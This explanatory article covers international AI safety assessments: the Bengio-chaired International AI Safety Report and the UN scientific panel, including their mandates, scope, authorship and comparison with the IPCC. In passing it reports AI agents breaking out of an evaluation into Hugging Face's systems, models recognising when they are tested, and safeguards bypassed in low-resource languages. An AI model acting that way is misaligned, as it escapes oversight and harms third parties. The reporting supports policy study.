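# International Scientific Assessments of Advanced AI Safety: Their Purpose and Policy Role

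## What an international scientific assessment of AI safety is

An international scientific assessment of AI safety is a review in which experts from many countries gather existing research on what advanced artificial intelligence can do, what harm it might cause and how to reduce that harm, and judge how strong the evidence is. The experts do no new research. Governments are the main intended readers. There are two series of such assessments. Governments commissioned the first, the International AI Safety Report ("the Report"), at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in the United Kingdom, in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The second comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ("the UN Panel"), a group of 40 experts that the United Nations General Assembly established by resolution in August 2025.

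Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the latest edition of the Report as a "synthesis of the existing research", which involves comparing findings and drawing conclusions from them. For example, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a short update from October of that year, compared existing results on computer programming. The best AI models could by then solve over 60% of the problems in a well-known collection of real programming tasks, up from about 40% in late 2024. However, an analysis of the same collection had found up to 35% word-for-word overlap between the models' text and the problems, which suggests that the models had memorised some of the questions during training. On a different test, whose designers had tried to rule out memorisation, the top model without external tools solved 53% of the medium-difficulty tasks and none of the hard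 ones. The update concluded from these results that test scores of this kind are a limited guide to real programming work.

An international assessment serves a different purpose from other documents about AI safety. Original research produces new findings. For example, one team timed human programmers on a set of tasks, then worked out how long a task an AI system could complete half of the time. Bengio and colleagues only reported the result, a rise from 18 minutes to over two hours within about a year. A test of a single model is narrower and measures how one system performs under given conditions, as with the early scores that OpenAI shared for its model o3 in December 2024. A technical standard sets out an agreed way of doing something, so that organisations can show they have followed it. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, specifies what an organisation's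 system for managing AI must contain. Regulations are binding. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine providers that fail to do so. An assessment is not binding, and companies cannot be certified against it.

The boundary between assessment and original research is slightly blurred. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues used capability forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios for 2030 developed with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Bengio's foreword calls this material "new research", and strictly speaking it goes beyond reviewing published work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is easy to mistake for an assessment. It draws on the Report,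 and Bengio sits on its steering committee, but it lists what researchers should study next.

### General-purpose AI, frontier AI and AI safety

*General-purpose AI* means AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Familiar examples are chatbots that can draft a letter, write computer code and summarise a court judgment, and AI agents, which can plan and carry out actions on a computer with little human oversight. Narrow AI does one thing or a few very similar things, such as playing chess or ranking search results. The distinction depends on adaptability, so a system that seems specialised can still qualify as general-purpose. Bengio and colleagues include AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the structures of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt models of this type to many other problems in biology.

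*Frontier AI* is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, so the systems it includes change. In January 2025, o3 was a frontier model. By that October, several newer models had solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, at gold-medal level. The group of frontier systems will probably have changed again by the time an assessment of them is published.

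*AI safety* has no single agreed definition. In the Report, it means preventing harm from three sources. People may use AI maliciously, such as for fraud or cyberattacks. AI may malfunction, in ways that range from inventing facts to escaping human control. The spread of AI through society may itself create what the Report calls systemic risks, such as the displacement of workers. "Risk" here combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI and study its dangers. The British one, which helps run the Report's secretariat, changed its name to the AI Security Institute in 2025.

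Key terms do not always mean the same thing in every document. In the EU's AI Act, "systemic risk" refers to large-scale harm from particular models, not to the effects of widespread use. "Loss of control" causes more confusion. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues used it to mean AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose this risk. Seven months later, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, used the phrase for a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An agent that broke out of a test before engineers shut it down could meet the Panel's definition but would fall outside Bengio and colleagues'. The two texts may therefore seem to contradict each other,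 when much of the difference lies in the wording.

### The publications so far

The Report began with an interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), six months after the Bletchley summit. It described research on general-purpose AI as "not yet settled science", and the experts said openly that they continued to disagree on minor and major questions. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had a wide scope, with sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition dropped these sections to concentrate on emerging risks, meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Two short Key Updates appeared between the full editions. The first covered new capabilities, and the second, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered safeguards.

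The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, in July 2026. The assessment covers seven domains, including the economy, human rights and child safety, so its scope is much wider than that of the 2026 edition of the Report. The Panel has since added two thematic briefs, which are shorter texts on a single subject. The September brief examines an incident in summer 2026 in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The November brief covers what countries need to benefit from AI. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), it appeared just before a summit on AI safety that Barbados and the UN hosted in Bridgetown. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a listing by the UN's network for innovation, gives a date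 two days earlier than Xinhua's.

| Date | Publication | Contributors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim Report | 75 experts | Bengio |
| January 2025 | First full Report | 96 experts | Bengio |
| October 2025 | First Key Update: capabilities and risk implications | The Report's writing team | Bengio and colleagues |
| November 2025 | Second Key Update: technical safeguards and risk management | The Report's writing team | Bengio and colleagues |
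| February 2026 | Second full Report | Over 100 experts | Bengio and colleagues |
| July 2026 | UN Panel's Preliminary Report | 40 members | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
| September 2026 | UN Panel's first thematic brief: AI agents and loss of control | 40 members | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
| November 2026 | UN Panel's second thematic brief: AI capacity-building | 40 members | UNIN |
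| Due by May 2027 | UN Panel's first comprehensive annual report | 40 members | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |

The head counts for the Report include advisers as well as writers. A team of over 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, and the figure of 100 also includes those who guided or reviewed the text.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

An assessment needs more than scientific accuracy to serve its purpose, since governments have ignored many accurate reports. Researchers who study science advice often start from *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (David Cash and colleagues, 2003), which examined efforts to apply science to environmental and development policy. It concluded that such efforts tend to influence decisions when the people concerned find the information credible, salient and legitimate.

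*Credibility* is the scientific adequacy of the evidence and arguments. Few ministers can check a claim about AI capabilities themselves, so they judge credibility by the writers' standing, the references, whether outside specialists have reviewed the text, and whether the writers admit what they do not know.

*Salience* is relevance to a decision that the assessment's user currently faces, so it varies between governments. A government with a leading AI developer on its territory may want to know whether tests before release can detect dangerous capabilities. Most governments have no such developer, and the UN Panel's November brief may be more useful to them. Xinhua reports that, according to the Panel's members, a country can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build its own. UNIN's summary says they also found that users can get around a model's safety protections more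 easily in some languages with little digital text than in English, which is a practical warning for a health ministry about to buy a chatbot.

*Legitimacy* is the perception that the process was fair, i.e., that the people who produced the assessment were unbiased and took account of the values and interests of those it affects. If five researchers at one American company wrote a flawless review of the risks of AI agents, it could be credible and salient, but many governments would still refuse to base policy on it. This is one reason why the Report has an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and why the UN Panel draws its members from every region. The United States had a nominee among the Report's advisers in 2025 but is not on the 2026 list, which may affect how officials in Washington receive the Report.

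Users judge all three, so the same text can pass with one audience and fail with another. Cash and colleagues also found that the three are tightly connected, and that strengthening one normally weakens the others. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes one such tension in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke argues that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence for their work to be credible. Oweke thinks institutions that fail to balance these needs lose their authority.

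Speed creates another tension, between salience and credibility, which both series have already faced. Work on the first full Report stopped on 5 December 2024 to leave time for the final steps before publication in January. In those few weeks OpenAI shared its results for o3, which were far better than any earlier model's on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio had to add a note at the front advising readers that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments. The careful process had left the text slightly out of date by the day it was published, and the Key Updates were a response to this problem. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl presented them in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* as a way to give policymakers timely evidence while keeping to the standards of the full edition.

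The UN Panel went further towards speed with its September brief. It released an "advance unedited version" on 21 September 2026, only months after the incident the brief dealt with and as heads of state and government were gathering in New York for the General Assembly. The timing was excellent for salience, but moving this quickly meant using a single recent event as the main case, which drew criticism within about two weeks. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) asked why the Panel had picked this incident and objected that it had treated the break-in mainly as a fault in the models rather than a failure of corporate oversight. They also complained that the Panel's workings are opaque, which is an objection to its legitimacy.

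The charge about oversight is partly overstated. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI named neglect of basic cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson when it announced the brief, although it called the way developers train agents the graver concern. A slower, fully edited brief could have met the same objection, because the dispute is over how to interpret the event. The complaint about the choice of case is harder to dismiss. With more incidents to compare, the Panel could have shown whether this one was typical, but it probably couldn't have finished the brief in time for the September meeting.

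## What the assessments are asked to establish

Governments set out what they wanted from the two series in three short documents. The earliest is the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement from 2 November, the second day of the Bletchley summit. The countries present agreed to support a report that would give them a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and keep it current as capabilities grew. The report was to summarise the best existing research "rather than producing new material", and to identify priorities for further research. It was to have a narrow scope and to complement work at the UN and the OECD.

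Three months later, British officials turned the statement into objectives and working rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). They asked for up-to-date syntheses of the scientific literature and an assessment of "the scientific basis of current discussions" about advanced AI. The second task is harder than summarising research because it means finding out how much evidence supports claims that people already make in public. One such claim is that chatbots could help people build biological weapons. In the 2025 edition, Bengio reported new experiments in which an AI system had sometimes produced better plans for making such weapons than human experts with internet access. Carrying out such a plan would still require substantial extra resources and expertise, so the claim had some experimental support, but mostly for the planning stage.

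UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), contains the UN Panel's mandate. An advisory body to the UN Secretary-General had recommended such a panel after studying the gaps in international discussions of AI for nearly a year. According to Minkara (2026), the body had concluded that those discussions needed a factual basis grounded in science. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote and instructed the Panel to synthesise and analyse existing research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, in one summary report a year and in thematic briefs where the Panel thinks them necessary. The Panel presents the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties that the resolution also created.

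The largest difference from the British texts is the word "opportunities", since those texts mention only capabilities and risks. The resolution also limits the Panel to non-military uses of AI. In the 2025 edition, Bengio had likewise left autonomous weapons to other forums.

The three texts combine four tasks, although only the 2024 principles mention all of them.

| Task | 2023 statement | 2024 principles | 2025 resolution |
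|---|---|---|---|
| State what is known | Summarise the best existing research on frontier AI | Synthesise the literature and state where experts agree | Synthesise and analyse research on opportunities, risks and impacts |
| Map expert disagreement | Not mentioned | Acknowledge where and why experts disagree | Not mentioned |
| Name gaps in evidence | Identify research priorities | Acknowledge the limits of the evidence | Not mentioned |
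| Give governments a common starting point | Build a shared understanding that informs national and international policy | Build a shared understanding and assess the basis of current discussions | Present the report at the Global Dialogue and update the General Assembly up to twice a year |

The General Assembly did not tell the Panel to record disagreements or gaps, but the *Preliminary Report* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) describes the Panel's mandate as documenting the evidence, the points of consensus and disagreement, and the most urgent gaps in knowledge. This is a sensible reading of the resolution, since experts could hardly synthesise a divided literature without mentioning the divisions. On the British side, the request for research priorities disappeared between 2023 and 2024. The Report still identifies where research is missing, but a separate group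 of scientists in Singapore took up the task of deciding what to study first.

### What success at each task would look like

Stating what is known, one of the four tasks, is difficult because established findings must be kept separate from the predictions people attach to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* did this well for cyberattacks. It reported that an AI agent had identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition, and that criminals and state-associated groups were actively using AI in their operations, but said it was uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. A minister can therefore accept that criminals use AI without accepting that defenders are losing. Such findings soon become outdated, though. Five months later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reported that new models had raised the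 number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%.

The 2024 principles require the writers to explain where and why experts disagree, not just list their opinions. The executive summary of the 2025 edition comes close to just listing opinions on loss of control. It reports that some experts consider it implausible within the next several years, some consider it likely, and some think it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention, but it does not explain why they disagree. The interim edition was more helpful. In it, Bengio explained that views on the major risks often differ because experts have different expectations about how fast capabilities will advance, what steps society will take to limit the risks, and how well those steps will work. Research may settle some of the question about speed, but society's response depends partly on what the governments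 reading the text decide to do.

The debate over AI's effect on jobs shows what a good account of a disagreement might include. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that some economists expect new jobs to offset the losses, while others argue that automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI added mixed evidence. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while researchers had found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages in Denmark. The Panel took this as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers, which could explain some of the difference.

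Describing a gap in the evidence is useful if somebody could act on the description. The Panel listed seven areas in which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, and some of its descriptions are much easier to act on than others. On the environment, it pointed out that there is no standard way to measure and report the energy, water and materials that AI uses from manufacture to disposal. A regulator could respond by requiring companies to report in a common format. On AI's effects on society as a whole, it wrote that researchers poorly understand how individual conversations with AI add up to changes in civic participation or social cohesion. This is true, but it gives a research funder little idea of where to begin.

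Assessments are more useful when they also explain why a gap in the evidence exists. Sometimes nobody has done the study, and sometimes the people who hold the evidence don't share it. Bengio noted in 2025 that much of the research relevant to biological and chemical risk is classified, and the Panel observed that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. More academic studies would do little to close gaps caused by withheld evidence. Governments would need better access to what companies and security agencies already know.

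Unlike the other tasks, giving governments a common starting point depends on governments using the assessment as well as on experts writing it well. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offered its *Preliminary Report* as a "common scientific starting point" for the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva. The panel launched the report on 1 July 2026 and the meeting began on 6 July, so delegations had less than a week to read it.

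The Panel's figures on computing power, for example, could serve this purpose. In 2025, 75% of the combined power of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters was in the United States, 15% in China and 10% in the rest of the world. One government might respond by building its own data centres and another by negotiating cheaper access to American ones. If the figures serve their purpose, the two governments could debate these policies without first disputing the numbers. However, the Panel also cited a UN estimate that 118 countries, over half of the world's total and most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. Their absence limits how widely any starting point is shared.

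The two series show signs of converging. The Panel cites the 2026 edition of the Report repeatedly and has adopted its term "evidence dilemma" for the problem of having to decide before the evidence is conclusive. Because Bengio chairs the Report and co-chairs the Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, this is weak evidence that two separate groups have reached the same view, and no evidence of whether governments have.

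### How scope changes the answer

The scope of an assessment depends on which AI systems and which of their effects it covers. The 2023 statement limited the systems to be covered, and the 2024 principles called for comprehensive coverage of those systems' risks. The first two editions of the Report therefore dealt only with general-purpose AI, but with many types of harm. The interim edition already had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. In a closing note, Bengio wanted the next edition to cover the environment and the global "AI divide" in more detail, but acknowledged that greater breadth might mean less depth.

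Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope of the 2026 edition, organising it around three questions: what general-purpose AI can do, what emerging risks it poses, and what approaches exist for managing those risks. The questions in the 2025 edition were nearly the same, and the important change is the word "emerging". The 2026 edition dropped the sections on bias, privacy, the AI divide, market concentration and other topics, and added one on human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues justified the narrower focus by saying that the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is thinnest. They also cited the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments had singled out particular safety risks at the frontier of AI.

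The boundary is looser than this suggests, because Bengio and colleagues kept the category of systemic risks, which come from widespread use and need not arise at the frontier. For example, the section on autonomy discusses "AI companion" apps, which have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of increased loneliness. That harm seems to depend at least as much on how many people use the apps, and how they use them, as on what the most advanced models can do. Bias could have been included on similar grounds, especially since Bengio had reported new evidence of subtler forms of it a year earlier.

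The UN Panel divided its findings into seven domains:

- AI science, advances and trajectories
- applications in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The Panel stated that it had concentrated on some of the most pressing opportunities and risks and had not tried to consider them all. It deals mainly with general-purpose AI but also includes some narrow systems. The Report covers narrow systems only where evidence about them bears on general-purpose AI.

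Suppose a government is deciding whether to use AI in its hospitals. The 2025 edition of the Report warns about patient privacy and biased outputs. The 2026 edition says that AI systems still fabricate information and that people tend to trust automated outputs without enough scrutiny. Neither edition gives much idea of how many patients might benefit.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described how AI helped to screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, helping to save thousands from preventable blindness. The programme worked with an existing care network that made sure patients received treatment. The Panel also described machine translation errors in Tigrinya, a language that 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation had turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and told patients that they had received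 intravenous insecticides when the original said antibiotics. Officials who read only the Report might decide to wait, but after also reading the Panel's work, they might go ahead with eye screening in districts that have follow-up care and keep automatic translation out of the consulting room until somebody has tested it in the local language.

### Covering risks without benefits

The Report's focus on risk has been controversial since the interim edition. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel, objected in that edition's section for differing views that the general tone was "excessively negative". Seoighe worried that readers might think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did, and that this would weaken the text's effect on policymakers. Seoighe also asked for more on how AI affects society and for a discussion of human rights assessments, whose absence was "a significant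 omission". In *‘The stakes are high’*, a Silicon Republic article on the Report, Seoighe credited the British team with addressing the point about individual rights in later versions. The 2026 edition leaves most questions of that kind to the UN Panel and similar bodies.

A more political objection came out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School held in July 2024. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) points out that many countries care at least as much about the benefits of AI as about its risks. These include low-income countries that fear missing out on the technology, and China and France, which want to develop their own AI industries. An assessment that covers only the risks of advanced AI may look to them like an attempt to set the world's priorities, and without their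 support its findings may lead to little action.

A simpler problem is also that a government deciding whether to allow or fund a use of AI has to compare what it might gain with what it might lose, and a risk assessment covers only the possible losses. Delay can also do harm, as the Indian patients show. Bengio accepted this in the 2025 edition, which describes the benefits of general-purpose AI as vast but beyond its scope, and says that holistic policymaking has to consider both benefits and risks.

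The main reply is that effort should go where the least is known. Developers have a much stronger commercial reason to publicise their products' strengths than their failures, so an independent group can add more by studying the failures. Pouget and colleagues also argued that a wider scope makes it harder to work quickly and gives governments more to disagree about, and that countries such as the United Kingdom and the United States might object that it weakened the discussion of risk. They therefore recommended a broad UN assessment on a cycle of several years and a separate, more technical annual assessment of the risks of advanced AI. A similar arrangement now exists, but the UN Panel also has to report every year.

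Uncertainty alone does not quite justify leaving out benefits, however. The first gap on the UN Panel's list is that economists cannot yet say whether the time AI saves on individual tasks will add up to growth in the whole economy. The list also includes the environment, which the 2026 edition of the Report dropped. If uncertainty were the only test, the Report would cover both subjects. A stronger defence is that some of the risks it covers could be severe and hard to reverse, and that another body now looks at the subjects it leaves out. This defence was not available in 2024 or 2025, when the Report was the only assessment of its kind, so the objection to these omissions had more force then.

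Including benefits does not necessarily make an assessment more optimistic. The UN Panel promised a "balanced" analysis, meaning one that weighed the data without undue optimism or pessimism. Yet the central warning in the UN's own summary of the *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Some of the gloom that Seoighe noticed may therefore come from the evidence itself.

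### Setting research priorities in Singapore

In April 2025, over 100 people from 11 countries, including scientists and officials, met in Singapore to identify the problems that AI safety researchers should work on. This was the part of the 2023 request that the British principles had dropped. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) draws on the Report and earlier research agendas, and groups the problems under assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It covers technical research but not policy research. The 2026 edition added a fourth area, societal resilience, because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

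An assessment differs from a statement of research priorities even when both deal with the same problem. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for AI models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability might go unnoticed before release. Further evidence could show that this finding is wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* made it a priority to develop tests that still work on models that can recognise them. This is a judgement about where money and talent should go, and people could reject it while accepting the finding, for instance because they thought another problem was more urgent.

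Agreement on priorities may still be easier to reach than agreement on facts. An expert who thinks loss of control is likely and one who thinks it implausible can both want better tests, since good tests would help show who is right. Competing companies may also benefit from cooperating on such work. Song and colleagues compared them to Boeing and Airbus, which share information on aviation safety despite competing for customers.

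Funders can also use a list of priorities to see where knowledge is not the main obstacle. On child safety and image-based abuse, the 2026 contributors considered the science comparatively mature. They attributed the remaining difficulty to poor standardisation, slow adoption and safeguards that users can easily remove from a model.

The Singapore documents do not replace the Report's work on disagreement. Song and colleagues revised their draft over several rounds of comments to bring out points of broad consensus, so it is a poor guide to where the participants disagreed. They also wanted to encourage more investment in safety research. The Report has no such mandate, and the 2024 principles require it to present disputes among experts objectively, including any over whether a risk is serious enough to justify that investment.

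## Who writes, reviews and approves the assessments

How fairly an assessment presents a dispute depends partly on who has final say over its text. The Chair has final say over the Report. The UN Panel's 40 members decide jointly, and no government can change what they write. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, governments must approve the summary for policymakers line by line before it is published.

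### How the Report comes together

The UK government commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who also sat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, to chair the Report. Under rules the government published in February 2024, the Chair makes the final decisions on the scope, the members of the writing group and the content, including the wording. The Chair also appoints senior advisers to guide the writers. The Secretariat, which runs the project day to day, may suggest writers but cannot choose them.

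For the interim edition, Bengio had a scientific lead and a writing group of 16. The team for the 2026 edition was about twice that size, with two lead writers and three chapter leads. According to Bengio and colleagues, outside specialists read early drafts. The team then put together a single draft and sent it to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers and the Chair adopted comments "where appropriate", so no reviewer could block a sentence.

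The Expert Advisory Panel is the only part of this process that governments fill themselves. In 2024 it had 32 members, one each for 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The OECD has since gained a seat. Some nominees are academics, but the July 2025 membership list also includes France's national coordinator for AI, a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce and a senior Sony executive nominated by Japan. Members must meet at least twice for each report and comment on drafts. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues were describing the panel's contribution as "technical feedback only". Members are also expected to promote the findings in their own countries, which is probably the closest the Report comes to a commitment from governments.

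The role of companies has changed a lot since the interim edition. Bengio kept private-sector representatives out of that edition to avoid conflicts of interest, except for the Sony executive, who was a government's nominee. In his closing note, he acknowledged that companies had driven most of the recent advances and also did research on risk, and he invited them to submit evidence for the next edition. Eighteen companies reviewed the draft in 2026, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

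Developers can therefore comment on an assessment of their own products before it is published. This seems reasonable, since they know things about their systems that nobody else does and the writers can ignore their comments, but it makes the Chair's independence more important. About 30 civil society organisations reviewed the same draft. At least five of them, including the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also had a staff member on the writing team. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it means that some of the outside review came from the writers' colleagues.

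### One recorded dissent

Under the 2024 rules, the Chair and the Secretariat seek consensus among the advisers. If that fails, the Chair decides. Advisers who still disagree with the near-final text can have their view printed in a footnote or an appendix.

In the interim edition, only one of the 32, Ciarán Seoighe, did so. Seoighe's two notes, on the negative tone and the missing material on society and human rights, appear at the end under the heading "Differing views". Seoighe also wanted later editions to cover regulatory approaches that could reduce harm to society, as well as technical ones.

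The 2026 edition covers part of this in a section on building societal resilience, but its narrower focus leaves human rights largely to other bodies. Seoighe was still Ireland's nominee in July 2025.

The 2026 edition's contents list has no "Differing views" section, but some nominees may still have disagreed with the text. The writers may have settled objections during the review, and advisers whose job is to give technical feedback have less reason to object to the tone. Serving officials may also hesitate to record a disagreement next to their country's name, which is how Seoighe's notes appeared. The interim edition's experts were open about their disagreements, yet almost none of these appeared on the page for differing views.

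The government had promised to review the rules before any further reports, and had limited their sections on organisation and disputes to the first two publications, the interim edition and the full edition of January 2025. But the official web page for Bengio's report records only one change between February 2024 and July 2025, a new list of advisers. By July 2025, planning for the 2026 edition had been going on for five months. The old rules seem to have stayed in use by custom, while practice changed to admit the OECD and the companies.

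This leaves a small uncertainty about who is in charge. The 2024 rules give the Chair the final say on wording, but Bengio and colleagues wrote that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" under the Chair's leadership. The difference would matter only if the Chair and the writers disagreed about a finding, and then the rules would favour the Chair, provided they still apply.

### How the UN Panel chooses its members

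The UN chose its Panel's members through an open competition. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied between 25 September and 31 October 2025. The Philippine news outlet Inquirer Plus reports that the UN's office for digital technologies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the UN's agency for education, science and culture (UNESCO) reviewed the candidates. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Minkara notes that their term runs until 11 February 2029.

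The UN General Assembly's conditions for the list were outstanding expertise, a balance of regions and genders, no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and no UN employees. The 40 people chosen were 19 women and 21 men of 37 nationalities, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. The United States, which voted against the Panel, complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen it. Whatever the motive, the complaint has some merit, because although the criteria were public, far more than 40 of the applicants must have met them.

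The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and may elect up to three vice-chairs. They chose Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs at their first meeting, on 3 March 2026.

Candidates must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep these disclosures up to date. Members also have the legal status of UN "experts on mission", which means they have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. Outsiders can't check how well these obligations work. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the report came without declarations of individual members' interests. The paper compares this with the European Medicines Agency, which puts its experts' declarations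 in a searchable database, and with the IPCC, which keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee to review them. It stresses that it has no evidence of improper influence.

In June 2026, the EU's delegate asked the Panel's co-chairs how they managed conflicts of interest in practice, given that many members had ties to technology companies or national research institutes. One member, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba Cloud, the computing arm of a large Chinese technology company, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). According to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic record of the session, Ressa replied by citing the balanced membership, members' service as individuals, collective drafting and continued contact with every region, but did not explain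 what happens when the Panel discusses a member's own employer. A rule that members must withdraw from such discussions would answer the EU's question better, and Tucker and colleagues recommended one.

### How the UN Panel adopts a text

After their first meeting, the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI divided into seven working groups, one for each domain of the *Preliminary Report*. Members ranked the groups they wanted to join. A volunteer in each group kept it on schedule but had no extra say, and any member could read another group's drafts or attend its meetings. At a three-day meeting in Madrid in April, the Panel added an editorial group to make urgent decisions, with at least one volunteer from each working group. The whole Panel also met online every week. The Panel counted over 60 virtual meetings before it published the report on 1 July, four months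 after it first met.

Nobody outside the Panel has to approve its findings. The members adopted the report by "broad consensus", with a notice that no member was expected to endorse every point. The Panel has not said how broad a consensus must be. Ressa told the General Assembly that any member could challenge wording, add evidence or record that they could not support a formulation, and that this dissent "stays visible". It may have been visible to other members, but Tucker and colleagues found that the published text contained only the general notice, although the Panel's stated task includes documenting scientific disagreement.

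The Panel also seems not to have had the wide outside review that the Report goes through. It described its first text as a foundation for later consultation with external experts, and Bengio told the Assembly that a mechanism for this was still only a possibility. The Panel had four months to write about seven domains, which left little time for outside review. Without it, errors that a specialist reviewer would have caught were more likely to remain.

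### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

The IPCC, which the UN set up in 1988, shares the work between scientists and governments. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes the process. Governments and other organisations nominate experts, and a bureau of experts selects the authors from among them. The authors work in three groups and reach agreement through discussion, not votes. They express any remaining uncertainty in fixed terms, each of which corresponds to a range of probabilities. Several rounds of external review follow.

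Governments then make line-by-line edits to the Summary for Policymakers, the short text that most officials read. The scientists can veto any change that does not reflect the scientific consensus. A government can therefore argue for a weaker version of a true claim, but it cannot insert a claim that the scientists consider false.

In return, governments that endorse the summary should not renegotiate its content in the UN's climate talks. This gives the summary what Bommasani, quoting earlier research, calls a "perceived binding force". Endorsement commits governments to the findings, but not to any particular cut in emissions.

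| | The Report | UN Panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The UK government chose the Chair, who appoints the writers; governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly appoints members from the Secretary-General's list | A bureau of experts selects authors from nominations |
| Who writes | Over 30 writers in 2026 | The 40 members, with drafting support from UN staff | Authors in three working groups |
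| Who approves | The Chair | The members, by broad consensus | Authors agree on the findings; governments approve the policymakers' summary line by line |
| How dissent is shown | Advisers' views in footnotes or an appendix | A notice that members need not endorse every point | Alternative interpretations in the text and comments from dissenting authors or reviewers |
| How long it takes | Six months for the interim edition, about a year for 2026 | Four months for the *Preliminary Report*, then one report a year | Six assessments in 37 years |
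| Source | UK government; Bengio and colleagues | UN General Assembly; Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Bommasani; Tucker and colleagues |

### What government approval would gain and cost

The obvious drawback of government approval is delay. The first full edition of the Report fell behind events in the few weeks between the end of writing and publication, so even a short round of negotiations would have made it more outdated. But approval explains only part of why an IPCC assessment takes about six years and the Report about one. The IPCC spends much of its time on nominations, drafting and repeated reviews of a very large literature, and would still need years without government approval.

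The other common worry is that governments would soften the findings. Bommasani reports a slightly different criticism of the IPCC, that because its authors seek consensus, they concentrate on expected outcomes they can estimate numerically and may leave out or play down more extreme possibilities. In AI, experts disagree most about the extreme risks.

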